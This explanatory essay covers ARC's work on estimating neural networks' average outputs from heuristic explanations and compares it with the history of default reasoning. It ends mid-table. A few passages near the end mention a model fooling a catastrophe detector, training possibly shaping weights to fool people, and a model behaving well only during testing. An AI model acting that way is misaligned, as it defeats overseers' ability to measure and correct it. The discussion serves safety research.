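# Exact expected outputs as a test of heuristic explanations of neural networks

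## What does it mean to estimate a network's average output from an explanation?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights. It takes a list of numbers, repeatedly multiplies and adds them according to the weights, applies a simple non-linear operation between rounds, and returns an output. Once training has fixed the weights, the same input always gives the same output. The network therefore has a definite average output for any specified distribution of inputs, even if no one can compute it.

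Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that does theoretical work on making AI systems safe, use this average to test explanations of networks. They define an explanation as a formal description of a network's internal structure. A computer program uses the description as advice for estimating the average output, and the explanation does well if the estimate is close to the true average. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows an explanation to be as long and as unreadable as the network itself, whereas most other research on interpreting neural networks aims for a partial understanding that people can grasp.

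### Expected output, variance and squared error

The computation under study can be a network with particular weights or something much smaller, such as a logic circuit, as long as it stays the same from one run to the next. An input distribution gives every possible input a probability, for example by making all strings of 100 bits equally likely. The *expected output* is the average of the computation's output over that distribution, written E[M(x)], where M is the computation and x is a random input. If the output is always 0 or 1, the expected output is the probability of getting a 1. The *correct value* is the true expected output, whether or not anyone knows it.

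Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, pose the problem for the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their algorithm receives the weights of a particular MLP and must estimate that network's average output when each input number comes from a standard Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. "Random" in the title refers to how they picked the weights, which then stay fixed while the inputs vary. Theorists more often fix the input and average over many possible choices of weights, which tells them about networks in general rather than one in particular.

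The *variance* of the output measures how much the output varies from input to input. It is the average squared difference between the output on a single input and the expected output. The *squared error* of an estimate is the squared difference between the estimate and the correct value.

### Sampling, or working from the structure

The usual way to estimate a network's expected output is to draw inputs at random, run the network on each, and average the results. This is called a *sampling estimate*, or Monte Carlo estimate. With N independent samples, its squared error averages the variance of the output divided by N, so taking a hundred times as many samples cuts the typical error by a factor of ten. The method requires no knowledge of how the network works, and it would give the same answer for a program that computed the same outputs with deliberately unintelligible code.

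A network's average output can also be estimated without sampling, by deriving it from the structure of the computation. Wu and colleagues compare the choice to evaluating a definite integral, which can be estimated by averaging the function's height at random points but is far quicker to calculate with a formula, where one exists. For a network, the structural method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to work out roughly how the values in the first layer are distributed, then those in the second, and so on to the output. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that this can yield an estimate without running the model. ARC calls such estimates *mechanistic*, a word that still has no agreed formal definition, and conjectures that they can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time (the "matching sampling principle").

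*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives a small example in which each whole number up to 2^30, a little over a billion, is scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors (counting repeats) and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score. The sampling method scores m numbers picked at random and reports their average, assuming that the remaining numbers behave like the ones sampled. The structural method starts by guessing that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score has no bearing on another's, so its first estimate is zero. After scoring m numbers, it adds up their scores and divides the total by 2^30 rather than m, because every number not yet scored still counts as zero.

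The researcher admits that the structural method could do very badly here. It rests on two assumptions, and mathematicians have proved only that the scores are equally common.

### Heuristic arguments

Exact calculation is infeasible for most networks, so an estimate based on structure has to make assumptions. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed a way to make these assumptions explicit. Their starting rule, the *presumption of independence*, applies when we have estimates for two things and know of no relation between them. For two events, we multiply the probabilities, so P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B). For two quantities, we multiply the averages, so E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]. If we later find a relation, we revise the estimate. Christiano and colleagues don't claim the rule as their own. The mathematician Terence Tao had described it in a 2012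 blog post as the "basic heuristic", and they wanted to know whether anyone could turn it into a formal system.

The first example concerns twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number x between 1 and N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime. The presumption of independence gives 1/(ln N)², and hence about N/(ln N)² twin primes below N.

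That estimate needs correcting. If x is a prime larger than 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. Together with the other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%. A correction can also overturn an estimate completely. The same initial argument predicts just as many prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

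A *heuristic argument* is an argument of this type. Its steps are deductive except where they rely on a default assumption, and further arguments can overturn it. It accounts only for the relations that someone has noticed so far, while a proof has to rule out every possible coincidence, so a heuristic argument is much easier to find but also much easier to overturn.

To formalize this, Christiano and colleagues start from a proof verifier, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or, if the proof fails, no verdict. They then define a *heuristic estimator* as an efficient program that takes a quantity X and a set of heuristic arguments π1, …, πn and returns a numerical best guess at X. Unlike the verifier, the estimator always returns an answer, even when it has no arguments. It also takes a set of arguments, whereas a verifier needs only one proof,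 because any single heuristic argument may need correcting in light of another.

The definition alone is weak enough that it allows an estimator Christiano and colleagues consider extremely unreasonable. This estimator accepts only proofs that X lies between two bounds, and it returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds it has. Suppose A and B each equal 0 or 1, but are defined in such complicated ways that nobody can prove anything more about them. The product AB then lies between 0 and 1, so the estimator returns 1/2, where the presumption of independence would suggest 1/4. It also returns 1/2 for A(1−B), for (1−A)B and for (1−A)(1−B). These four estimates add up to 2, even though the four products always add up to 1.

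### A circuit with three inputs

A small logic circuit shows the whole procedure at work. Its inputs are three fair bits, z1, z2 and z3, each equal to 1 with probability 1/2 and independent of the others. An AND gate gives 1 if both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is, and an XOR gate gives 1 if exactly one is. The circuit computes

- A = z1 AND (z2 OR z3)
- B = z2 AND (z1 OR z3)
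- output = A XOR B

Suppose first that we treat the two inputs of every gate as independent. The gate z2 OR z3 gives 0 only when both bits are 0, so its estimate is 1 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4. The estimate for A is then 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and B gets 3/8 in the same way. The output is 1 when A is 1 and B is 0, or the reverse, which gives

(3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47.

With only eight possible inputs, we can also find the correct value by listing them all.

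| z1 | z2 | z3 | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 in two of the eight rows, so the correct average is 2/8, or 0.25. The gate-by-gate estimate is nearly twice that, with a squared error of about 0.048. Averaging only four random runs of the circuit would do about as well, because the output's variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, which gives an expected squared error of 3/64, or about 0.047.

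The table also shows where the estimate went wrong. A and B are each 1 in three of the eight rows, so both figures of 3/8 are exact, and the whole error arises at the final gate. A and B are not independent, because both depend on z1 and z2. They are both 1 in two of the eight rows, a probability of 1/4, whereas the presumption of independence gives 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64, a little over half the true figure. XOR gives 0 when both inputs are 1, so underestimating how often this happens makes the estimated output too high.

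We can correct the mistake without the table. A requires z1 to be 1, and B requires z2 to be 1. If z1 and z2 are both 1, both OR gates give 1 as well, whatever z3 is. A and B are therefore both 1 exactly when z1 and z2 are, which happens with probability 1/4. The probability that exactly one of two events occurs is the sum of their probabilities minus twice the probability of both, so the revised estimate is

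3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4,

which is the correct value. The remark about z1 and z2 is a very small explanation of the circuit, in the sense that it describes a piece of structure and an estimator can make use of it. (In a case this simple it is also a proof.) Christiano and colleagues work through a slightly different three-bit circuit with the same two figures, 30/64 and 2/8, and they too trace the error to an input that two gates have in common.

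Listing every case is only practical for small circuits, since a circuit with 256 input bits has 2^256 possible inputs. The gate-by-gate method can still be used for large computations, and for networks it is called *mean propagation*. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, described it in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. We take the average of each input and carry the averages forward through the network, multiplying them wherever the network multiplies the corresponding quantities.

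Xu gives squaring as an example of where mean propagation fails. If a quantity averages zero, mean propagation estimates the average of its square as zero, but the true average is positive whenever the quantity varies. The estimator needs advice to keep track of the variance, and often of how pairs of quantities vary together. Xu describes a heuristic argument as a list of the ways in which the presumption of independence is false. That list has one entry for the three-bit circuit but could be enormous for a large trained network.

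### Why anyone wants such estimates

The practical motive for estimating a network's average output is to learn how often the network would do something unacceptable before it happens. Developers mostly judge a network by running it on test examples, but a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably not turn up in a million tests. ARC imagines attaching a detector that labels each of the network's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not, so that the expected output of the combined system is the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the detector gives a 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10^−18. Estimating this by sampling would take around 10^18 runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them.

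This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. This is the same mistake as in the three-bit circuit, but the error is much larger.

### The question

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues said they wanted an estimator that accepts the heuristic arguments people find intuitively valid without also accepting spurious ones. A correct value seems a firmer standard than intuition, since anyone who doubts that the shared bits matter in the three-bit circuit can count the rows of the table. Does having a correct value, then, remove the need for intuition when choosing among explanations? The logicians and computer scientists who earlier tried to formalise commonsense inference also studied conclusions that hold by default but can be overturned by new information,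 and they had no such value to check their theories against.

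## Why were formal theories of commonsense inference tested against human judgement?

From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", most people conclude that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they take the conclusion back, although they still believe both premises. This is *default reasoning*, in which people draw conclusions that normally hold and withdraw them when they learn of exceptions. It doesn't fit classical logic, where anything that follows from a set of premises still follows after we add more premises. Logicians call a system without this property *nonmonotonic*.

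AI researchers wanted such systems because a program that deals with everyday matters can't rule out every exception before it acts. Three of them appeared in one volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1980. Raymond Reiter's default logic adds rules such as "if x is a bird, and nothing you believe rules out x flying, conclude that x flies". Applying the rules until no more apply gives an *extension*, a consistent set of beliefs, and the same premises can have several. In John McCarthy's circumscription, the premise is that every bird flies unless it is abnormal, and we consider only situations in which no more is abnormal than the premises require. Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle added a symbol to logic that means roughly "it is consistent to believe that".

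All three give the expected answers about Tweety, as long as "penguins don't fly" is written as a rule without exceptions. The expected answers are the ones people would give. Watching a real bird wouldn't be a better check, because a sound default conclusion can be false. For example, it is reasonable to expect a bird to fly even if it has a broken wing that nobody knows about.

### The Yale shooting problem

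Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, complained that logicians had studied the technical details of nonmonotonic logics and ignored practical problems, while people with practical problems used default rules loosely and hoped the logic would support them. They wrote out a small practical problem in full to see what followed from it in three logics, one of which was McDermott's own.

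Their problem is about facts that persist over time. If John wakes up and then eats breakfast, he is presumably still awake, but in classical logic this doesn't follow without an extra axiom that eating breakfast doesn't put people to sleep. We would need a similar axiom for every event and every fact it doesn't change. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had named this the *frame problem* in 1969, and researchers hoped to solve it by assuming by default that facts persist.

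The story has one person, one gun and three events: someone loads the gun, waits, and then shoots the person. There are four axioms.

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After a loading event, the gun is loaded.
3. If someone shoots while the gun is loaded, the person is dead afterwards, and the fact of being alive is "abnormal" with respect to that shot.
4. Any fact that holds before an event also holds after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event.

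Circumscription then minimizes abnormality. If we work forwards from the beginning, we need not suppose that anything abnormal happens during the loading or the waiting. The person is therefore still alive and the gun still loaded when the gun is fired, so the person dies. This is the conclusion Hanks and McDermott intended.

We can also reason backwards from the end. Suppose the shot isn't abnormal with respect to being alive. By axiom 3, the gun can't have been loaded at the time of the shot. But it was loaded before the wait, so by axiom 4 something abnormal happened during the wait and the gun became unloaded. The person therefore survives.

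| | Intended outcome | Unwanted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | being alive, at the shot | being loaded, during the wait |

Every outcome has at least one abnormality, because without an earlier one the gun would stay loaded and the person would stay alive until the shot, which would then be abnormal by axiom 3. Circumscription rejects an outcome only if another outcome's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. Here each of the two outcomes has one abnormality, and the two abnormalities differ, so it rejects neither. The only conclusions that follow are those true in both outcomes. We can conclude that the person is alive after the wait, but not whether the person is alive at the end of the story. Hanks and McDermott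 showed that the other two logics have the same problem.

The mathematics was correct. The unwanted outcome satisfies all four axioms, which contain no information about how often guns unload themselves. Hanks and McDermott called the result a failure because it contradicted what they had meant by the axioms. They had chosen the subject partly because people have "even stronger intuitions about what inferences should then follow" than about how to write the axioms.

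Their paper also contains an example in which they didn't count the same formal outcome against the logic. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and Richard Nixon was both. Default logic gives two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't, so nothing follows about his pacifism. Hanks and McDermott found it hard to imagine what else the logic could conclude. We can judge this outcome acceptable for Nixon and unacceptable for the shooting only because of what we know about politics and guns.

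Researchers soon proposed repairs. Yoav Shoham suggested preferring outcomes in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which selects the intended ending. Hanks and McDermott pointed out that this wouldn't suit every story. If several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. Henry Kautz gave another counterexample, in which someone parks a car and later finds it gone. Preferring late abnormalities leads to the conclusion that a thief took it at the last possible moment, which nobody would infer. Hanks and McDermott published a revised version of their paper as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). When Baker and Ginsberg offered their own solution in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, they remarked that after so many responses it was hard to imagine what another could contribute.

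Hanks and McDermott's deeper objection was that each repair used a rule chosen to fit a conclusion already accepted on other grounds. They saw the preference for late abnormalities as the real theory, and thought that writing it as a logical axiom did nothing to justify it.

### Agreed answers and disputed ones

Testing a theory on examples with obvious answers became general practice. In 1989 Vladimir Lifschitz published a list of 25 benchmark problems for nonmonotonic reasoning, with the answers that researchers generally accepted. Elio and Pelletier (1993), in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, explain that he published it partly because there was so much doubt about which inferences a logic should allow. All later theories were supposed to give the listed answers.

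In the first problem, blocks A and B are heavy, heavy blocks are normally on a certain table, and A isn't on it. The listed answer is that B is on the table. The second problem adds that B is red, which is supposed to make no difference. The thirteenth problem is the Nixon example in general form, and the listed answer is that we can conclude nothing about Republican Quakers.

A list like this is useful only where experts agree, and often they didn't. "A Clash of Intuitions", a 1987 paper by David Touretzky, John Horty and Richmond Thomason, catalogued disagreements among researchers about inheritance, the passing of properties from a class to its subclasses and members. Some wanted a system to draw no conclusion about Nixon, while others wanted it to list both sets of conclusions and let the user choose. They also disagreed about when specific information should override general information.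 Suppose that elephants are normally grey, royal elephants are not, and Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant. It seems clear that Clyde isn't grey. Now suppose that men normally drink beer, chaplains don't, and George is both a chaplain and a marine. The pattern of classes and exceptions is the same, so a system that works only from the pattern must treat George like Clyde. But many people hesitate about George, because marines might drink more than other men.

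The philosopher John Pollock used problem cases to reject whole theories, including earlier versions of his own. As the encyclopedia article *Defeasible Reasoning* explains, he distinguished two ways to defeat a default conclusion. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, and an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this instance. In one of his cases, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink. Normally that is a good reason to think it is pink, but Robert becomes unreliable about his surroundings whenever a pink elephant is near. If we conclude that the elephant is pink, we therefore have reason to doubt Robert's report, which was our only reason for the conclusion.

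In Reiter's logic, a case with this structure has no extension. A set of beliefs that includes the conclusion blocks the rule that led to it, and a set that leaves the conclusion out has no excuse for not applying the rule. If "follows" means "belongs to every extension", as Hanks and McDermott proposed, then absolutely everything follows, including claims that have nothing to do with elephants. Most readers will agree with Pollock that we should decline to believe that the elephant is pink and go on reasoning normally about everything else. That agreement is all the evidence there is. (Christiano and colleagues worked in much the same way in 2022, when they collected heuristic arguments that people find convincing.)

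### Asking people who aren't experts

If a theory is tested by whether its answers are obvious, the result depends on who judges them. Pelletier and Elio (1997), in *What should default reasoning be, by default?*, objected that AI researchers justified their work on default reasoning by pointing to how well ordinary people do it, but then relied on their own intuitions instead of finding out what ordinary people do.

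Elio and Pelletier based their case for this testing on a difference between default reasoning and deductive logic. If most people get a deductive problem wrong, we can show them a situation in which the premises are true and their conclusion is false. Such a situation doesn't show that a default conclusion was a mistake, since everyone accepts that it may be false when the premises are true. Elio and Pelletier therefore held that the conclusions people actually draw define what a theory of default reasoning is about. On this view, a theory that yields different conclusions is wrong about its subject, much as a grammar of English would be if it ruled out sentences that English speakers regularly use.

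For their first experiment, Elio and Pelletier turned Lifschitz's first four problems into everyday stories and gave them to 80 introductory psychology students. One story has two electric drills, a Craftsman and a Black & Decker. Electric drills are normally in the utility cabinet, but the Craftsman is on the workbench. The students had to say where the Black & Decker was. The benchmark answer is the cabinet, because one exception isn't supposed to affect conclusions about anything else.

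Each student answered all four problems twice, with different stories. One version contained only the facts in the benchmark, and the other added sentences about what the two objects had in common. Some students were told where the exception was, while others were told only that it wasn't in its usual place. Some answered for themselves and others on behalf of a robot. They wrote their own answers and could write "can't tell". They were also told that no answer was right or wrong.

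Overall, 58.5% of the answers matched the benchmark. Another 10% put the object with the exception, 17.6% were "can't tell" and 13.9% were something else. The proportion that matched depended heavily on details that the benchmark treats as irrelevant:

| Share of answers matching the benchmark | No similarities mentioned | Similarities mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Students knew only that the exception broke the rule | 76% | 52.5% |
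| Students knew where the exception was | 60.5% | 45% |

The third benchmark has two rules, and each block breaks one of them. When students answered for themselves, only 43.7% of their answers matched the benchmark's, compared with 60% or more on the other three problems. Elio and Pelletier suggested that people who find an object unusual in one way expect it to be unusual in others. When students answered for a robot, 52.5% of answers matched, but "can't tell" answers rose from 15% to 27.5%, which may mean that students wanted robots to be more cautious than themselves.

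Pilot results on inheritance fit the list's answers just as poorly. About 90% of students agreed that birds other than ostriches fly, but the figure fell to 53% when the problem also mentioned that bats fly. When asked whether Republican Quakers are hawks or pacifists, half the students gave a definite answer, split evenly between the two, although the official answer is that we can't tell.

Elio and Pelletier (1996), in *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions*, then examined what kind of similarity matters. In one problem, students were told that medical journals are usually in the health sciences library but that *Cardiac News* is in a departmental reading room, and were asked where *Drug Developments* is. One group of 23 students got no further information. A second group learned that both journals were Canadian and had light-blue covers, and a third learned that both were expensive,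 in daily use and often stolen. Over four such problems, the proportion who applied the rule was 70% in the first group, 54% in the second and 45% in the third. The third group's result seems reasonable, because theft could explain why a library would keep a journal somewhere else. The drop in the second group is harder to defend, though Elio and Pelletier allowed that the features they had considered irrelevant might have been relevant.

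In the same paper, 64 students answered inheritance problems about natural kinds, such as trees, and human products, such as musical instruments. When the problems gave the sizes of the classes, 72% and 69% of students inferred that an unmentioned member of a subclass had its default property in the two problems about natural kinds, but only 47% and 41% did so in the matching problems about human products. Without the sizes, 69% did so in both problems about human products. A separate study, *Psychological Evidence for Assumptions of Path-Based Inheritance Reasoning*, found that people pass properties down a chain of classes to some extent, but don't handle negative information or more specific classes as the literature predicted.

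In the benchmarks' defence, the version closest to Lifschitz's original wording produced 76% agreement, so the experts weren't far from the majority. The other versions arguably pose different problems because they contain different facts. That argument is fair for the stolen journals, but less so for the third benchmark, whose added rule comes from Lifschitz's own list.

The defender can also say that a theory should describe how people reason at their best (their competence) and needn't copy their lapses. Pelletier and Elio rejected this reply. Their experimental results give them some support, because people's answers shifted in a consistent direction when the stories changed, and careless answers would have been scattered.

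The most serious reply is that people can be wrong about uncertain matters as well as deductive ones. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman named Linda, and 85% of respondents judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. It can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If human judgement defined correctness, a theory of probability would have to include this mistake. The general worry goes back to Gottlob Frege, who argued that logic is about what follows, not what people think follows. Pelletier, Elio and Hanson (2008) examined several ways of basing logic on psychology and concluded that some of the classic objections to doing so still hold. Wheeler, in *Applied Logic without Psychologism*, gives up the assumption behind the dispute, that logic supplies norms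 for reasoning as such. He treats a logic as a language for representing things and asks how to apply it as one.

### Defaults as high probabilities

The Linda example works because probability theory supplies a standard that doesn't depend on what respondents say. Some researchers tried to give default reasoning such a standard too. The philosopher Ernest Adams had worked out a suitable logic of conditionals in the 1960s and 1970s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl applied it to defaults in the late 1980s. In this approach, "Birds fly" means that the probability of flying, given that something is a bird, is very close to 1. A conclusion follows from a set of defaults if we can guarantee it a probability as close to 1 as we like by making the probabilities of the defaults close enough to 1.

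Take three defaults: birds fly, penguins don't fly, and penguins are birds. Let each have exceptions at a rate of at most δ. Then

P(flies | penguin and bird) = P(flies and bird | penguin) / P(bird | penguin) ≤ δ / (1 − δ).

If δ is 1%, the chance that a penguin which is also a bird flies is at most about 1.01%, and it shrinks towards zero as δ does. The rule about penguins therefore overrides the rule about birds. Touretzky and his colleagues had to debate when specific information should take precedence, but here the answer follows from a line of algebra.

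The same method shows that few conclusions follow. We can't conclude that red birds fly, because red birds might be one in a million and all flightless, which would barely change the proportion of all birds that fly. The listed answer about Lifschitz's red block doesn't follow for the same reason. In 1990 Pearl proposed an additional rule, called System Z, which assumes that everything is as normal as the defaults allow. This lets us conclude that red birds fly. But because penguins are abnormal birds in one respect, they lose all the other default properties of birds, so we can't infer "penguins have wings" from "birds have wings". Critics counted that as a defect, again because the missing conclusion is obvious.

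It is also unclear whether "birds fly" is a claim about probability. The article *Defeasible Reasoning* describes a view on which the sentence would still be true if a freak accident had left every surviving bird unable to fly. Delgrande observes in *What's in a Default?* that most research has studied methods of inference and neglected what a default means.

In 1990, Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor instead listed general principles that any reasonable system of default inference should obey, whatever its subject. Under one of them, cautious monotony, if we add one of our conclusions to our premises, we should keep our other conclusions. Whether a system obeys this principle is a mathematical question, and Reiter's logic doesn't. Suppose it has two default rules: "assume p, if that is consistent", and "given p or q, assume not-p, if that is consistent". With no other premises,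 only the first rule can apply, so we conclude p, and therefore also "p or q". If we now add "p or q" as a premise, the second rule can apply before the first. There are then two extensions, and p no longer follows.

This is a test of consistency between answers. The midpoint estimator of Christiano and colleagues failed a similar test because its estimates didn't add up. Such tests can expose a bad system even when no one knows any of the correct answers, but many systems that give different answers will pass. The rules also need defending. A stronger rule, rational monotony, requires us to keep our conclusions when we learn something that we had no reason to rule out. Robert Stalnaker attacked it with an example about composers. We believe that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French, and then learn that Verdi and Bizet came from the same country. We still think that Satie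 was French, but can no longer rule out that Verdi was French too. If we then learn that Verdi and Satie also came from the same country, we should still conclude under the rule that Satie was French. Stalnaker thought we should suspend judgement, since all three might have been Italian.

### Which class, and in which language?

Fahiem Bacchus, Adam Grove, Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller came closest to a single correct answer with a method called *random worlds*, which they set out at length in 1996. Given a vocabulary of properties and a fixed number of individuals, we list every possible world, meaning every way of assigning the properties to the individuals. We then discard the worlds that conflict with what we know and treat the rest as equally likely. Our degree of belief in a statement is the fraction of the remaining worlds in which it is true, in the limit as the number of individuals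 grows.

If we know that 90% of birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, the probability that Tweety flies is 0.9, because Tweety is equally likely to be any of the birds. Learning that Tweety is red doesn't change this, since in nearly all large worlds that fit our knowledge, red birds fly about as often as other birds. If we learn instead that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguins fly, the probability is 0.

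The degree of belief is an average, like a network's expected output, taken over possible worlds instead of inputs. The random-worlds method therefore gave theorists of commonsense inference a target number, but that number depends on a distribution that people have little independent reason to accept.

The method's answers depend on the choice of vocabulary. If "white" is the only colour word, an object we know nothing about is white with probability 1/2. If we divide "not white" into "red" and "blue", the probability drops to 1/3, although we have learned nothing about the object. The method also can't learn from samples. Suppose we see a thousand birds, all of which fly, and have no other information about how common flying is. The probability that the next bird flies is still 1/2, because the method gives equal weight to every combination of flying and flightless birds. Bacchus and his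 co-authors acknowledged both difficulties.

Even real statistics don't remove the need for a choice. Every individual belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and working out which frequency to use is the *reference-class problem*. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice was to take the narrowest class for which we have reliable figures. This works for penguins, which are a narrower class than birds, but fails for Nixon, as neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subclass of the other. Suppose that 90% of Quakers and 20% of Republicans are pacifists, and that Nixon is the only person who is both. Random worlds then gives

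(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69.

If we replace the percentages with "normally" and "normally not", the question has no definite answer, because the answer depends on which of the two rules has fewer exceptions.

The students in the journal experiment who dropped the default rule after reading about the thefts may have changed the reference class they were reasoning about. A librarian could count what fraction of all medical journals are in the health sciences library, then do the same for medical journals that are expensive and often stolen. The two frequencies might differ, and both would be correct. Elio and Pelletier suggested that a similar object might guide the choice of reference class. Counting can show whether someone has the right frequency for a class, but it can't show whether they chose the right class. With a neural network, the corresponding choice is the distribution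 of inputs.

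## Does a fixed network have one correct expected output, and can it be found?

Suppose a network takes n bits as its input. There are 2^n possible inputs, each input x has a stated probability P(x), and the network returns one number M(x) for it. The expected output is

E[M(x)] = Σ P(x) × M(x),

where Σ means that we add up the terms for all 2^n inputs. There are finitely many terms and each is a definite number, so the total is a definite number too. If two people disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong, however reasonable both answers seem. Researchers on default reasoning didn't have this advantage, and Hanks and McDermott could appeal only to what they had meant by their axioms.

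If the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution, there are infinitely many of them, and the sum becomes an integral, which may not exist. For example, if a function turns a single input x into e^(x²), its average is infinite, because the bell curve shrinks only as e^(−x²/2), too slowly to offset the function's growth. The activation functions of ordinary networks (the non-linear operations between layers) don't grow this fast. The average exists as long as they are measurable, a technical condition that any function in practical use meets, and grow no faster than some power of their input. Wu and colleagues call these two assumptions mild. The ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, satisfies both.

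Language models need one more decision, because they usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, and the same prompt can lead to different outputs. We can count the random draws as part of the input, or we can remove them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, removed them by always taking the token with the highest score. (This is Gabriel Wu; the Wu of "Wu and colleagues" is Wilson Wu.)

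The network, the distribution of inputs and the property of the output being measured determine the correct answer. But people have to choose the distribution and the property, as well as how to score an estimate.

### Choosing the inputs

The three-bit circuit described earlier has an expected output of 0.25 when its bits are fair. If each bit is instead 1 with probability 0.9, each of the two inputs that give a 1 has probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, so the expected output is 0.162. Both values are correct for their input distributions, and the circuit alone doesn't determine which distribution to use.

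Wu and Hilton defined eight distributions for their language models, including random hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, and English and Spanish words. They drew each token in a prompt independently, so the "English" distribution produces strings of common English words rather than sentences. They list this as a limitation.

ARC would eventually like to know how a model behaves on the inputs people will actually give it. A second model can provide a definite distribution of realistic inputs by generating them. In an example from ARC, a generator turns random bits into pictures of animals and a classifier then labels the pictures. Together, the two form one computation whose input is the random bits, and its expected output is as definite as that of the three-bit circuit. But this expected output is an average over the generator's pictures, which may differ from people's photographs.

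Often there is no such generator, only a collection of examples. A researcher at ARC describes the distribution that matters most as something like "plausible inputs for GPT-6", which nobody can write down. He thinks that estimating an average over it probably requires a prior, meaning an assumption about what kinds of distribution the examples could have come from. In his simplest case, the inputs are single numbers drawn from a Gaussian whose variance we know but whose mean we don't. We use the examples to estimate the mean, then calculate the model's average output over the Gaussian with that mean. With T examples, the squared error still shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but it can be smaller than the squared error from running the model on every example and averaging the outputs.

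For example, suppose the "model" squares its input, and the inputs have variance 1 and a true mean of 1. The correct value is 1² + 1 = 2. With 100 examples, averaging the squares has an expected squared error of 0.06. If we instead average the examples to get m and report m² + 1, which assumes the variance is 1, the expected squared error is about 0.04, a third less. The improvement depends entirely on that assumption. If the variance is actually 1.5, the correct value is 2.5, but the second method approaches 2 as we collect more examples, while the average of the squares approaches 2.5.

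This procedure also uses samples, which ARC otherwise tries to avoid. The researcher accepts this because the only way to learn how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice is to count. He thinks the danger lies in the model, because training has shaped its weights to look good to us and possibly to fool us, while nothing has shaped the data that way unless someone has tampered with it. He says ARC has spent very little time on the problem, which Wu and colleagues list as an open challenge. Until someone specifies an input distribution, "the model's average output in real use" isn't a definite number to test an estimate against.

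### Choosing the property

The property must be formal, so that a program can decide whether any given output has it. Wu and Hilton suggest formalising even "the model writes buggy code", by passing the output to GPT-4 with a prompt asking whether the code contains bugs and checking whether the reply ends in "YES". The probability of a "YES" is then well defined, but it is the probability that GPT-4 reports a bug, so the correct value doesn't count any bugs that GPT-4 overlooks.

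The same gap would matter much more for a detector of catastrophic outputs. ARC suggests building one from several copies of a strong language model that deliberate about whether an output is suspicious, but admits that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. An estimate could then match the detector's average to ten decimal places without showing how often the model causes harm. A detector can also be too sensitive. Wu and Hilton propose catching a model that behaves well only during testing by using a distribution broad enough to include any input the model might receive in use. They note that "catastrophe" would then need a very strict definition, since otherwise a harmless model might trigger the detector by accident.

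Training a model to behave well, and not only to avoid catastrophe, requires a definition of good behaviour. The researcher at ARC says this takes a mathematically well-defined function, even a slow and impractical one, that scores the model's outputs or states of the world. Nobody has such a function, and he points out that people have tried for centuries to capture morality in a concise set of rules without success. He finds it most plausible to aim for an AI that helps its users stay safe and learn about the world according to their present preferences, and defers to their future selves on hard questions. The scoring function would have to reward actions that make the world better in the users' eventual judgement, but not actions that merely sway that judgement. He calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

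### Choosing the error measure

Even when there is a definite correct value, reasonable people can disagree about which of two estimates is better. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million. One method estimates it at one in a hundred million, and another at three in a million.

| | Estimate of 0.00000001 | Estimate of 0.000003 |
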